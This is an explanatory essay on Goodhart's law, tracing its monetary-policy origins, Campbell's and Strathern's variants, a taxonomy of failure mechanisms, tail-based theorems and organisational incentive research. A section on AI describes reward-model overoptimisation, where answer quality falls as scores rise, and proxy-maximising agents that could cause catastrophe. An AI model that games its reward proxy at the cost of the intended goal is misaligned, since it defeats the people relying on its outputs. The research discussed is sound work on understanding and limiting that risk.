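# Goodhart's law and the mistake of judging systems by intended instead of actual outcomes

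## Stated purpose, measure and effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a less reliable guide to the world once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it, half in jest, in 1975, when he was advising the Bank of England on monetary policy. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers on education, public policy and, more recently, machine learning have also used the law.

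Goodhart's law explains how a measure goes wrong, but not how a failing institution can carry on for years while the people in charge sincerely believe that it works. Part of the explanation is that people habitually judge a system by the result its designers intended, and take the good intention and a favourable measurement as proof of a good result. Seeing the mistake requires separating a system's stated purpose, its measure and its effect, which ordinary talk about whether something "works" confuses.

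### What a 62% success rate shows

Suppose a city pays for a job-training programme to raise employment. The managers cannot track every trainee's whole career, so they run the programme by a simpler figure, the share of trainees in work after six months. This year the figure is 62%, and the mayor announces that the programme works.

The *stated purpose* of a system is what its designers, operators or promoters say it is for, in this case raising employment. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to observe; the managers' proxy is the share in work after six months. An *outcome*, such as the 62%, is whatever people observe after the system has acted, no matter what caused it. The *effect*, or impact, is the difference between the outcome with the system and the outcome without it, and the mayor has announced nothing about it.

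A *goal* is a result that someone wants from the system, whether or not anyone measures it, and it may differ from the stated purpose. The mayor may talk about employment but want a good headline before an election, while the trainees want steady work at decent pay. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone uses it to reward, penalize or select, as the city would if it renewed the training firm's contract only when the figure exceeded 60%.

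At face value, the 62% means that 62 of every 100 trainees had a job when somebody checked. But that depends on how the managers counted, which the headline leaves out. They may have counted everyone who enrolled or only those who finished. They may have left out people who did not answer the telephone, and may have counted four hours a week in a warehouse as work. The figure also covers a single moment, so it does not show whether the jobs lasted to the seventh month.

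Even an accurate count of trainees who find jobs does not measure the effect of a job training programme, because the people who sign up are mostly looking for jobs already, and some would have found one without the course. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe the same trainees with and without the course at the same time, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell began *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) with this difficulty. He observed that planners often cannot tell whether a project had any impact, because so much else would have been changing anyway and so many other projects might have affected the same figures.

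The relation is a subtraction:

effect = outcome with the programme − outcome without it

The city has the first quantity but not the second. Its 62% could therefore reflect a large benefit, no benefit, or even harm, since a course can keep people in class when they would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A low figure would be just as hard to interpret. A programme for people leaving prison after long sentences might report 15% and still be doing a great deal of good.

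All of this can happen without anyone cheating or trying to raise the number. The 62% can be honest and carefully collected even if the effect is zero. Goodhart's law concerns a different problem, which begins when people have a reason to push the number up.

### Goodhart's sentence and the British money supply

For most of the period from 1939 to 1971, the British authorities used direct controls to hold down bank lending. The Bank of England had come to think these controls inefficient and easy to get round. Whether it could do without them depended partly on how predictable the demand for money was. This demand is the amount of cash and bank deposits that people and firms choose to hold at a given level of incomes and interest rates. The Bank gave the question to its young monetary economist, Goodhart, who recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his results, published in 1970, suggested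 a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used the finding as one argument for reform. If the demand for money responded steadily to interest rates, officials could keep monetary conditions stable by moving interest rates and could let the banks compete.

The Bank published its plan in May 1971. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, calls it a decisive break with the old system. His equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The historian Duncan Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, writes that the Bank's equations were "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

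Goodhart agrees with critics that policy was far too lax, but he attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered much better interest rates on large deposits. At one point, some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. Each such loan added to £M3 without anyone having earned or spent more. The Bank had relied on the old equation to justify the reform, but that equation described how people held money under the previous rules.

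Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that they almost always failed worst for the particular definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for M1, which the Bank had not preferred, kept working. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated the pattern as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a later reference entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

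Goodhart was right to be modest about his claim. As he points out, the oil shock and the property boom of those years would have disturbed the equations anyway. Central banks had also tended to choose the definition of money with the best record so far, and the best performer of several often does worse afterwards by chance alone. Later evidence partly supported him. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports a 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that the targeted definition of money in each country behaved differently from the others. But "collapse" may be too strong a word for the British case. £M3 surged and later fell before inflation did the same, and many British monetarists concluded that broad money mattered more than ever.

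Britain first published a money-supply target in July 1976, according to Hotson (2010), *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, the recollections of an economist who worked at the Bank for most of that period. That was a year after Goodhart's Sydney paper, so the dates do not fit the common retelling that he was commenting on such a target, although his own reference entry can be read that way. What had failed by 1975 was an equation that officials had relied on in designing a policy. The targets that followed, mostly for £M3, lasted under Labour and Conservative governments until 1987. In July 1980 the Thatcher government cut interest rates although £M3 was still overshooting its range. By Hotson's account, the targets were never based on an equation and served mainly to restrain the government's spending departments.

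Goodhart wrote of a *regularity*, a relationship between two things that was real while it lasted. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April may well predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would discover that couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on people buying rings for their usual reasons, and the restriction changes how they behave. Economists know a more formal version of this argument as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned against predicting the results of a new policy from relationships that formed under the old one.

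### Campbell's law

Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent and puts Campbell's first. It is hard to tell from dates alone who was first, because Campbell's paper appeared in December 1976 but he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference.

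Campbell's statement has two parts, which he called laws. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to falsify it, and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover the second part, which is about the work being measured rather than the number.

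Pressure to raise police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, can distort both the measure and the work it measures. Some American officers failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case, which made the rate inaccurate. Campbell also cites research by Jerome Skolnick on a practice that undermined justice itself, in which burglars received lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some they had not committed. Another of Campbell's cases resembles the invented city's training programme. An employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". The placements were genuine and would all have passed an audit. Campbell took his evidence seriously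 but called it "predominantly anecdotal". It establishes that these distortions happen, but not how often they happen or how large they are.

### Strathern's wording

Strathern's sentence came from a third setting, the spread of formal audit through British universities. Her example was exam results. The more everyone expects a student to get an upper second-class degree, the less such a degree distinguishes one student from another. She took the name "Goodhart's law" from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and McIntyre (2000), who traces the law's history on a Cambridge web page, says she restated it more succinctly and more generally. Campbell had come close to her wording two decades earlier, when he wrote that test scores lose their value as indicators once they become the goal of teaching.

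Strathern's version is easier to remember, but it leaves things out. Goodhart's regularity was a relationship between two quantities, money and incomes, and that relationship broke down even though statisticians could count £M3 as accurately in 1973 as in 1970. Strathern mentions only "a measure", without saying what it measures, so readers can easily conclude that targets make numbers inaccurate. Sometimes they do, as with the unrecorded complaints, but in the employment office the count stayed correct and stopped indicating what it was meant to measure. Strathern's version also omits Goodhart's hedge that the regularity "will tend to" collapse, as did Goodhart's own restatement of the law in 1997.

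The blogger Dan Davies thinks the slip from "statistical regularity" to "measure" has done real damage, because it makes the law sound like a case against targets in general. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, reads the original as a narrower warning about steering by proxies for things that one cannot observe directly. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a perfectly good measure. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. His advice is to target the thing one cares about. (He places the original episode in the targeting of M0, a very narrow measure of money. By Goodhart's account the equation that failed was the one for £M3, and in 1975 Britain had yet to publish a money-supply target of any kind.)

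Davies is right that the popular wording lost something, and his advice is sound where anyone can follow it. But it offers less protection than his thermostat example suggests, because the people who report a measure, unlike a thermostat, may have careers that depend on it. A count of crimes is about as close to the thing itself as a police force can get, yet Campbell reports that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police under-recorded offences and moved others into less serious categories. Davies allows for this, since he treats the gaming of systems as a wider problem than Goodhart's. The city cannot follow his advice, because it cares about the employment that its programme adds, which no instrument measures directly.

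### From a declared purpose to a lasting failure

With these distinctions in hand, the way the training programme can fail, and go on failing, comes down to four steps.

1. Someone declares a purpose. The city says that the programme exists to raise employment.
2. A proxy stands in for the purpose. The managers record the share of trainees in work after six months, and the city ties the training firm's contract to it.
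3. Behaviour adapts to the proxy. Recruiters favour applicants with recent work experience, and staff steer the rest towards temporary posts that will outlast the six-month check.
4. The evaluator consults the purpose instead of the effect. The city's reviewer notes that the programme exists to get people into work, sees that 62% of trainees are in work, and reports a success.

The first three steps make up an ordinary Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines this as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A weakening or reversal of the relationship also counts. The size of the effect depends on the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly people, selection or training push the proxy upward. Making a contract depend on the figure applies more pressure than publishing it in an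 annual report.

A Goodhart effect need not last. If a reviewer estimated how the trainees would have fared without the course, and found that the placement rate was rising but the difference the course made was not, the city could change the measure or the programme. The fourth step removes that chance, because the reviewer cannot tell from the stated purpose whether the programme helps, does nothing or does harm. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, coined the dictum "the purpose of a system is what it does" because he distrusted appeals to declared purpose. The reviewer's error is easy to make in good faith, because people choose a proxy that resembles the purpose, and a rising proxy therefore looks like the purpose being achieved.

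Authorities do not always overlook manipulation in good faith. Goodhart observes in his reference entry that they often want to show they have met a target they set, and may not act on manipulation they notice so that they can claim success. A reviewer who looks only at a programme's purpose will just as readily let it continue when its staff are honest and there is no creaming, but it has no effect.

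The Bank of England found out within about two years that its equation had failed, because its economists could compare the growth of money with incomes and prices and see that the relationship no longer held. By the end of 1973 the Bank had introduced a new control, nicknamed the "corset", to curb the growth of interest-bearing deposits. The city, by contrast, has no comparable data on the jobs its trainees would have found on their own.

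## How a measure separates from its goal under pressure

The placement rate in the invented city could fail to reflect employment in several ways, and each needs a different fix. A training firm might have a high rate because of luck, or it might be so unlike other firms that the usual link between placements and good teaching does not apply. The city might have raised the rate by some means other than better teaching, or the firm's staff might have raised it for their own purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant call these four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant introduced them in an earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and the paper adds subtypes and simple models.

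### The four mechanisms

In each model, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M. The regulator sets a threshold and keeps every option whose score on M clears it. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

The regressional mechanism operates whenever the measure is imperfect. In the model M = G + noise, an option with a very high score probably has both a high goal value and some favourable noise. If the city renews the contracts of the ten highest-scoring firms out of a hundred, the winners will include some that teach well and some that scored well because a warehouse happened to open next door. Their average score will fall the next year. This is the mildest of the four mechanisms because the option with the highest score still has the highest expected goal value.

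The extremal mechanism appears when selection reaches a range where nobody has checked the measure against the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the goal equals the measure plus one quantity up to a certain score, and the measure plus a different quantity above it. Height, for example, tends to go with basketball ability over the ordinary range. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Simplification can cause the same failure. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve will predict well over the observed range and badly beyond it.

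The causal mechanism arises when the regulator changes something in the world instead of only choosing among existing options. Suppose that M and G rise and fall together because G causes M, or because something else causes both. Raising M by another route then leaves G where it was. The crudest example is a teacher who alters her pupils' grades. The city would do the same if it paid employers to keep trainees on until the six-month check, which would raise the placement rate without teaching anyone anything. This can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship. A developer with an accurate model of wind speeds may still go wrong, because building many windmills changes the wind.

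The adversarial mechanism involves other people with goals of their own. In the model, the regulator rewards M, so an agent who used to pursue only her own goal now pursues M as well, and looks for a way to raise it that the regulator had not considered. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras to kill them. Tying pay to a score creates the same situation in an office. Agents can also do damage without any reward if they know what the regulator will select on and make their own selection first.

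These mechanisms often occur together but can sometimes be told apart. The causal effect disappears when the regulator only picks among existing firms, since picking a firm does not change how it teaches. If the goal and proxy follow the same bell-shaped pattern even at the extremes, the extremal effect disappears but the regressional effect remains. The "adversarial" label identifies who causes the failure, while the other three describe how it happens, so the categories can overlap. Breeding cobras, for instance, is both an adversarial and a causal failure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post in reply, accepts that the adversarial category is useful but argues that it is far broader than the others and suggests ways to subdivide it.

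The adversarial and causal labels overlap in the case of the British money supply. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original law, and the borrowers who could profit by redepositing their loans fit that description. But the causal mechanism also applies, because the Bank of England had changed the rules under which the old equation held.

### What a score predicts when the error is normal

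The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let M = G + error, where the goal G and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The variance, which measures how widely values are spread, is 1 for the goal and v for the error.

Independent variances add, so the score has variance 1 + v. The score and the goal vary together only through the goal's own contribution, so their covariance is 1. The best prediction of the goal is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score:

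expected goal at score m = m / (1 + v)

When v = 1, goal and error contribute equally to the spread of scores. A score of 3 then predicts a goal of 1.5 and an error of 1.5, and a score of 4 predicts a goal of 2. Choosing the higher score remains right however high the scores go, but anyone who takes the score at face value will expect twice as much as they get on average.

Choosing from more candidates yields a better one on average, but also widens the gap between its score and its goal value. With v = 1, the best scorer out of ten has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected goal value of about 1.1. The best scorer out of a hundred has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected goal value of about 1.8.

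Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to AI systems that generate changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. The paper also examines such systems when they accept only changes with a positive test result. If a change does harm of size e and the test's error has a standard deviation of e, the change will pass about 16% of the time. When it passes, the test overstates its value by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement about half as large as the harm.

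*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this effect should not be called Goodhart's law, because a measure that was decent but imperfect before selection is no worse at the top of the range. The formula partly supports this objection. With v = 1, an extra point of score predicts an extra half point of goal at every level, so that regularity has not collapsed. But the *correlation* between score and goal is weaker among high scorers, because selection has removed most of the differences in score and left much of the error. The measure is therefore less helpful for choosing among finalists than among all the applicants, although nobody has gamed it.

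### Why the tail of the error matters

So far, extra selection has always helped. Whether it keeps helping depends on how often very large errors occur, that is, on the *tail* of the error's distribution. A normal distribution has a thin tail, so fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above it. A power law has a heavy tail, in which doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same factor no matter how large the error already is. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails.

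If a good candidate has a goal value of 1 and a poor one has a goal value of 0, the good candidate needs an error of at least 4 to clear a threshold of 5, and the poor one needs at least 5. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is than the poor one to clear the threshold, for three kinds of error.

| Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 110 | about 15,000 |
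| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, probability falling as size to the power 2.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal error, each extra unit of luck is harder to get than the last, so raising the threshold increases the good candidate's advantage. With exponential error, each extra unit is equally hard to get, and the advantage stays the same. With a power law, each extra unit eventually becomes easier to get, so anyone lucky enough to have an error of 9 might easily have had 10. The advantage then shrinks as the threshold rises, and the group that passes looks more and more like a random draw.

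El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results for these three kinds of error. They measured pressure by the fraction of candidates that the regulator keeps, and studied how the correlation between score and goal within that fraction changes as it shrinks. Goodhart's law is *weak* when this correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation does not advance the goal, and *strong* when the correlation turns negative and further optimisation harms the goal.

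When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal tends to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If it is 0.9 in the whole population, the standard formulas give about 0.66 among the top 12% of scorers, 0.54 among the top 1%, and 0.36 among the top one in a million. The expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore call this only a very weak version of the law.

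The example with exponential error uses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the selection threshold increases the expected goal at first. Once the threshold passes 1, the highest value the goal can contribute to the score, the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases is exactly zero, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the expected goal. If the error averages 0.1, the expected goal stays at about 0.9.

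Power-law error with the same bounded goal produces the strong law. The expected goal climbs, drops sharply, and eventually returns to its value without selection. The correlation turns negative along the way because the average amount by which power-law errors exceed a high cutoff grows in proportion to the cutoff. With the power law in the table and a threshold of 5, a poor candidate needs an error above 5 to get through. Such errors average about 8.3, so that is the poor candidate's average score. A good candidate needs an error above only 4 and has an average score of about 7.7. Therefore, among candidates who clear the threshold, the poor ones score higher on average.

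As long as the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate always needs less luck than a worse one to reach a given score. Every ratio in the table is therefore above 1, and selection can never leave the regulator worse off than picking at random. "Harm" here means only that stronger selection can lose gains that weaker selection had already made.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended the result beyond particular distributions. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to its average without selection as selection tightens. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit. They call the return to the average "catastrophic". A reader of an earlier essay version, *when is goodhart catastrophic*, objected that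 returning to the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", a term for an AI model losing one skill completely while learning another.

The tail of the goal's distribution matters as much as the tail of the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider the case where both follow power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers rises towards 1 as selection gets stricter, because an extremely high score then most likely comes from an extremely good candidate. If the error has the heavier tail, the strong version of Goodhart's law holds again.

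### How selective is too selective

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their results into a rule of thumb. Write ρ for the correlation between score and goal before any selection. The suggested limit is to keep no smaller a fraction of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, they put the limit at about the top 49%. At 0.99, it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

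The rule behind these figures applies only to heavy-tailed error. For normal error, the same paper gives a different rough bound, exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. This allows selection down to about the top 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and down to the top one in 50 billion at 0.99. Selection can go past these bounds without harm, since with normal error the correlation stays positive and the expected value of the goal keeps rising.

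A city that knew only that its placement rate had a 0.9 correlation with good teaching therefore couldn't tell whether to fund the best half of its firms or the best eighth. It would also need to know what kind of errors the rate contains, which the correlation doesn't show.

The rule is rough even for heavy tails. Its derivation assumes that the error is very small compared with the goal, but at a correlation of 0.9 the error's standard deviation is almost half the goal's. It also assumes that the goal has an upper limit. In the authors' example where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule would have stopped selection at one candidate in 256, but the reversal came only at about one in four million. When they computed results for error with a log-normal distribution, another common heavy-tailed shape, the expected goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, though they warn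 that the numbers may not be reliable. They list the soundness of the stopping rule as an open question.

### When the error depends on the goal

All these theorems, apart from a worst case, assume that the error is independent of the goal, but many proxies fail in a way that breaks this assumption. Another reader of *when is goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of smiles. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. This is the extremal mechanism, and independent random noise is a poor model of it.

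The reassuring results about thin tails can fail when the error depends on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1. Candidates whose goal value lies between −1 and 1 are measured with normal error of variance 4, and everyone else is measured perfectly. If everyone had the same error, the expected goal would rise without limit as selection became more extreme. Confining the error to the middling candidates makes the measure more accurate but far worse to select on, because almost everyone who clears a very high threshold is then a middling candidate with a large positive error. Extreme selection therefore cannot push the expected goal above 1.

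El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so a routine check of the measure would not detect a problem. But the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection tightens, it favours candidates whose errors have the heaviest tails, and the expected goal falls without limit.

They also ran a small simulation in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best of 100,000 versions of the algorithm achieved a goal value of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score achieved 986, less than 2% of that. The gap between proxy and goal appeared to be heavy-tailed. They do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real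 platforms, but it illustrates how a plausible mistake about users can produce a reversal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence and worked through two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal, with a covariance of c between them. If the goal's variance is a and the error's is b, the expected goal under strong selection approaches

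m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where m is the threshold. Setting a = 1, b = v and c = 0 gives back the earlier formula. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising, while the correlation among top scorers still fades to zero. The authors name this combination *benign* Goodhart. They conclude that with thin tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. That holds for jointly normal variables, but the example from Kwa and colleagues has thin tails too, and there the dependence changes everything.

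Their other case has an exponential goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection now drives the expected goal to zero, its lowest possible value. The fall is faster when the error's tail is thinner, which reverses the ranking from the independent case, where heavier-tailed error is worse. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one setting of the tail and to a sixteenth with a thinner one. An analyst who had measured the tail accurately but ignored the dependence would draw the wrong conclusion about which measure was safer.

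The definitions of "strong" and "weak" changed between the two papers. In 2024, "strong" meant that the correlation among top scorers turns negative. In 2025, it means that the goal approaches its minimum, and "weak" means that the expected goal stays below its maximum. The bounded goal with independent power-law error, which returns to its unselected average, is strong by the older definition and weak by the newer one.

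### Applying the results to AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the theorems to general-purpose AI, meaning systems trained for a wide range of tasks. Developers train such a system towards a formal objective, which can only approximate what they want because nobody can write out human preferences in full. The trained system will not satisfy even the formal objective exactly, since data, computing power and model size are finite. Some gap between the score and the intention is therefore certain.

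The paper argues that the error's tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's, because error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. It calls the strong Goodhart regime a "plausible default" for these systems under continued optimisation. Because nobody can locate the turning point in advance, the paper recommends limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

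Their premises imply a gap between objective and intention, but not a heavy tail. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and the step from "we cannot measure the tail" to "the tail is probably bad" is a judgement about complex goals. That judgement may be sensible to act on when the stakes are high, but being unable to measure the tail also makes the proposed limit hard to set. A developer who doesn't know where the turning point lies cannot tell whether a given limit falls before or after it, or how much benefit the limit gives up.

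In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But however little information is available, maximising some proxy would improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities were sufficiently constrained. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

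None of these results implies that every proxy turns harmful under enough pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisational collapse or worse, says this explicitly. The effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. In the theorems, for example, more selection keeps helping when the error is independent and has a thin enough tail.

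### Measuring the error

Researchers have seldom tried to find out which theorem applies to a real measure. To study the error, an analyst needs to know the goal as well as the score, and people use proxies because the goal is hard to observe. The city could follow a few hundred former trainees for ten years and compare their careers with their placement records. It would learn a good deal about typical errors but almost nothing about the errors that matter under strong selection, which are rare and enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how best to estimate the error's tail from a sample and how to tell whether the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice.

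AI researchers can collect scores more easily, because software can produce thousands of them. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the proxy scores separately for each question a user asks a language model. But each score reflects both the answer's true quality and the proxy's error, so a heavy tail could mean that a few answers are extraordinarily good or that a few are extraordinarily overrated.

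In one of the few attempts to check, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score an AI system's answers as a stand-in for human judgement, using tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are thin-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of quality, heavy optimisation of these scores should be safe. But earlier experiments had found that, past a certain point of optimisation, the quality of the answers fell as the scores rose. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

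## How organisations come to serve the measure

Most of the selection results assume that the options a regulator judges against a threshold are fixed, but employees react to the threshold. A trainer who learns that the city counts placements can change how she spends the next morning, and so can her manager. Sociologists, economists and accounting researchers have each explained such reactions, and they differ mainly over whether the people involved still know what the measure was for. This matters because a change in pay can redirect someone who knows the goal but neglects it, but may do little for someone who no longer knows what the goal is.

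### Goal displacement

Officials can lose sight of a goal even when no one pays them to. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton explained how in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office that deals with thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and offers a secure career to those who do. After some years they come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, which Merton called the displacement of goals. This does little harm in the ordinary cases the rules were written for, but it causes trouble in unforeseen cases, where an official who remembered the rules' purpose would make an exception.

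Merton's best example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation authorities held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship as a member of an American expedition.

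The officials received no bonus for refusing Balchen. If Merton is right, displacement should be worst among experienced and conscientious staff and show up more in unusual cases than in averages. In the invented city, an instructor might penalize a trainee for missing a class to attend a job interview. Merton illustrated his theory with examples but did not test how often displacement happens.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

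Many failures occur without any change in what people value, because people are simply doing what they are rewarded for. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 management article, collected cases in which organisations rewarded behaviour they were trying to discourage. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research.

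His most detailed case is the health claims division of a large American insurer, which wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much often kept quiet, and new staff in several sections soon learned the motto "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual pay rise gave them little reason to do better. Outstanding workers received 5%, ordinary ones 4%, and those guilty of gross negligence 3%, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. The firm had hoped to encourage performance, but it encouraged attendance instead. It did even that imperfectly, because the rule counted absences rather than days, so a ten-day sick leave counted the same as a two-day one.

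Kerr is less careful with another example. Broward County in Florida paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent, though the examination was the same. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 found the person incapacitated. The fees were plainly a bad idea, but the 95% rate doesn't show how many verdicts they changed. Families may go to court mainly when the case is already clear, and Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee either way.

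Kerr thinks that managers set up such schemes because they are drawn to simple numbers and reward the parts of a job that they can see. They may also put fairness ahead of results, as when an army spreads the danger by sending soldiers home after a fixed tour, whether or not it is winning the war. Some are hypocrites, who get the behaviour they want while claiming to want something else.

He also noticed that firms seldom check whether a new management programme was worth the money. The staff who would normally evaluate it are often the ones who persuaded senior managers to buy it, and they prefer to collect anecdotes about its success. The consultants who sold the programme also collect such anecdotes to show the next client.

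In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. A university might reward research because it trusts professors to care about teaching anyway. Kerr accepts that some people do a good job without being rewarded for it, but says the organisation is then only a "fortunate bystander". How much an organisation can rely on such people depends on how its rewards affect the work it doesn't reward.

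### A job with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Earlier economists had usually modelled a worker with one task and asked how strongly to reward it. With several tasks, pay affects how the worker divides their attention as well as how hard they work.

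Suppose that a trainer in the city's programme will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. She divides her time between placing trainees in jobs, which the city counts, and teaching them, which it cannot measure. The programme needs both, so let its benefit be the hours of teaching multiplied by the hours of placement. She doesn't mind how she splits the week, and when the city asks for an even split she agrees:

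20 × 20 = 400

The city then adds a bonus for placements. An hour of either task tires her equally, but only one earns extra money, so she moves all her time to placement and works ten hours more:

0 × 50 = 0

The teacher is working harder and the placement figures have risen, but the programme has become worthless because she no longer teaches. A larger bonus would make her spend more hours on placement and still none on teaching. Even a tiny bonus would have stopped her teaching, because she had no reason of her own to prefer it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the corresponding result for a homeowner who hires a builder. If some essential part of the work cannot be measured, and the builder will do a reasonable amount without extra pay, the best contract is a fixed wage. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, although aversion to risk was the usual explanation for weak incentives.

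Real trainers have habits and loyalties and would not give up teaching for a penny. A more general version of the model allows for this. If the measure is exact, so that luck plays no part in the worker's pay, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

bonus = value of an hour of measured work − d × value of an hour of unmeasured work

where d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. Say that an hour of placement is worth £30 to the city and an hour of teaching £40. If each extra hour of placement displaces half an hour of teaching, the best bonus is £10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives minus £10, and the city would do better to discourage placements. It could not easily charge trainers for them, since they would stop reporting them, so in practice it should pay no bonus at all.

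If placing trainees instead makes teaching easier, perhaps because employers tell the trainer which skills they need, then d is negative and the best bonus exceeds £30. Critics and supporters of paying teachers by test results therefore disagree partly over the factual question of whether drilling basic skills crowds out the teaching of reasoning or supports it.

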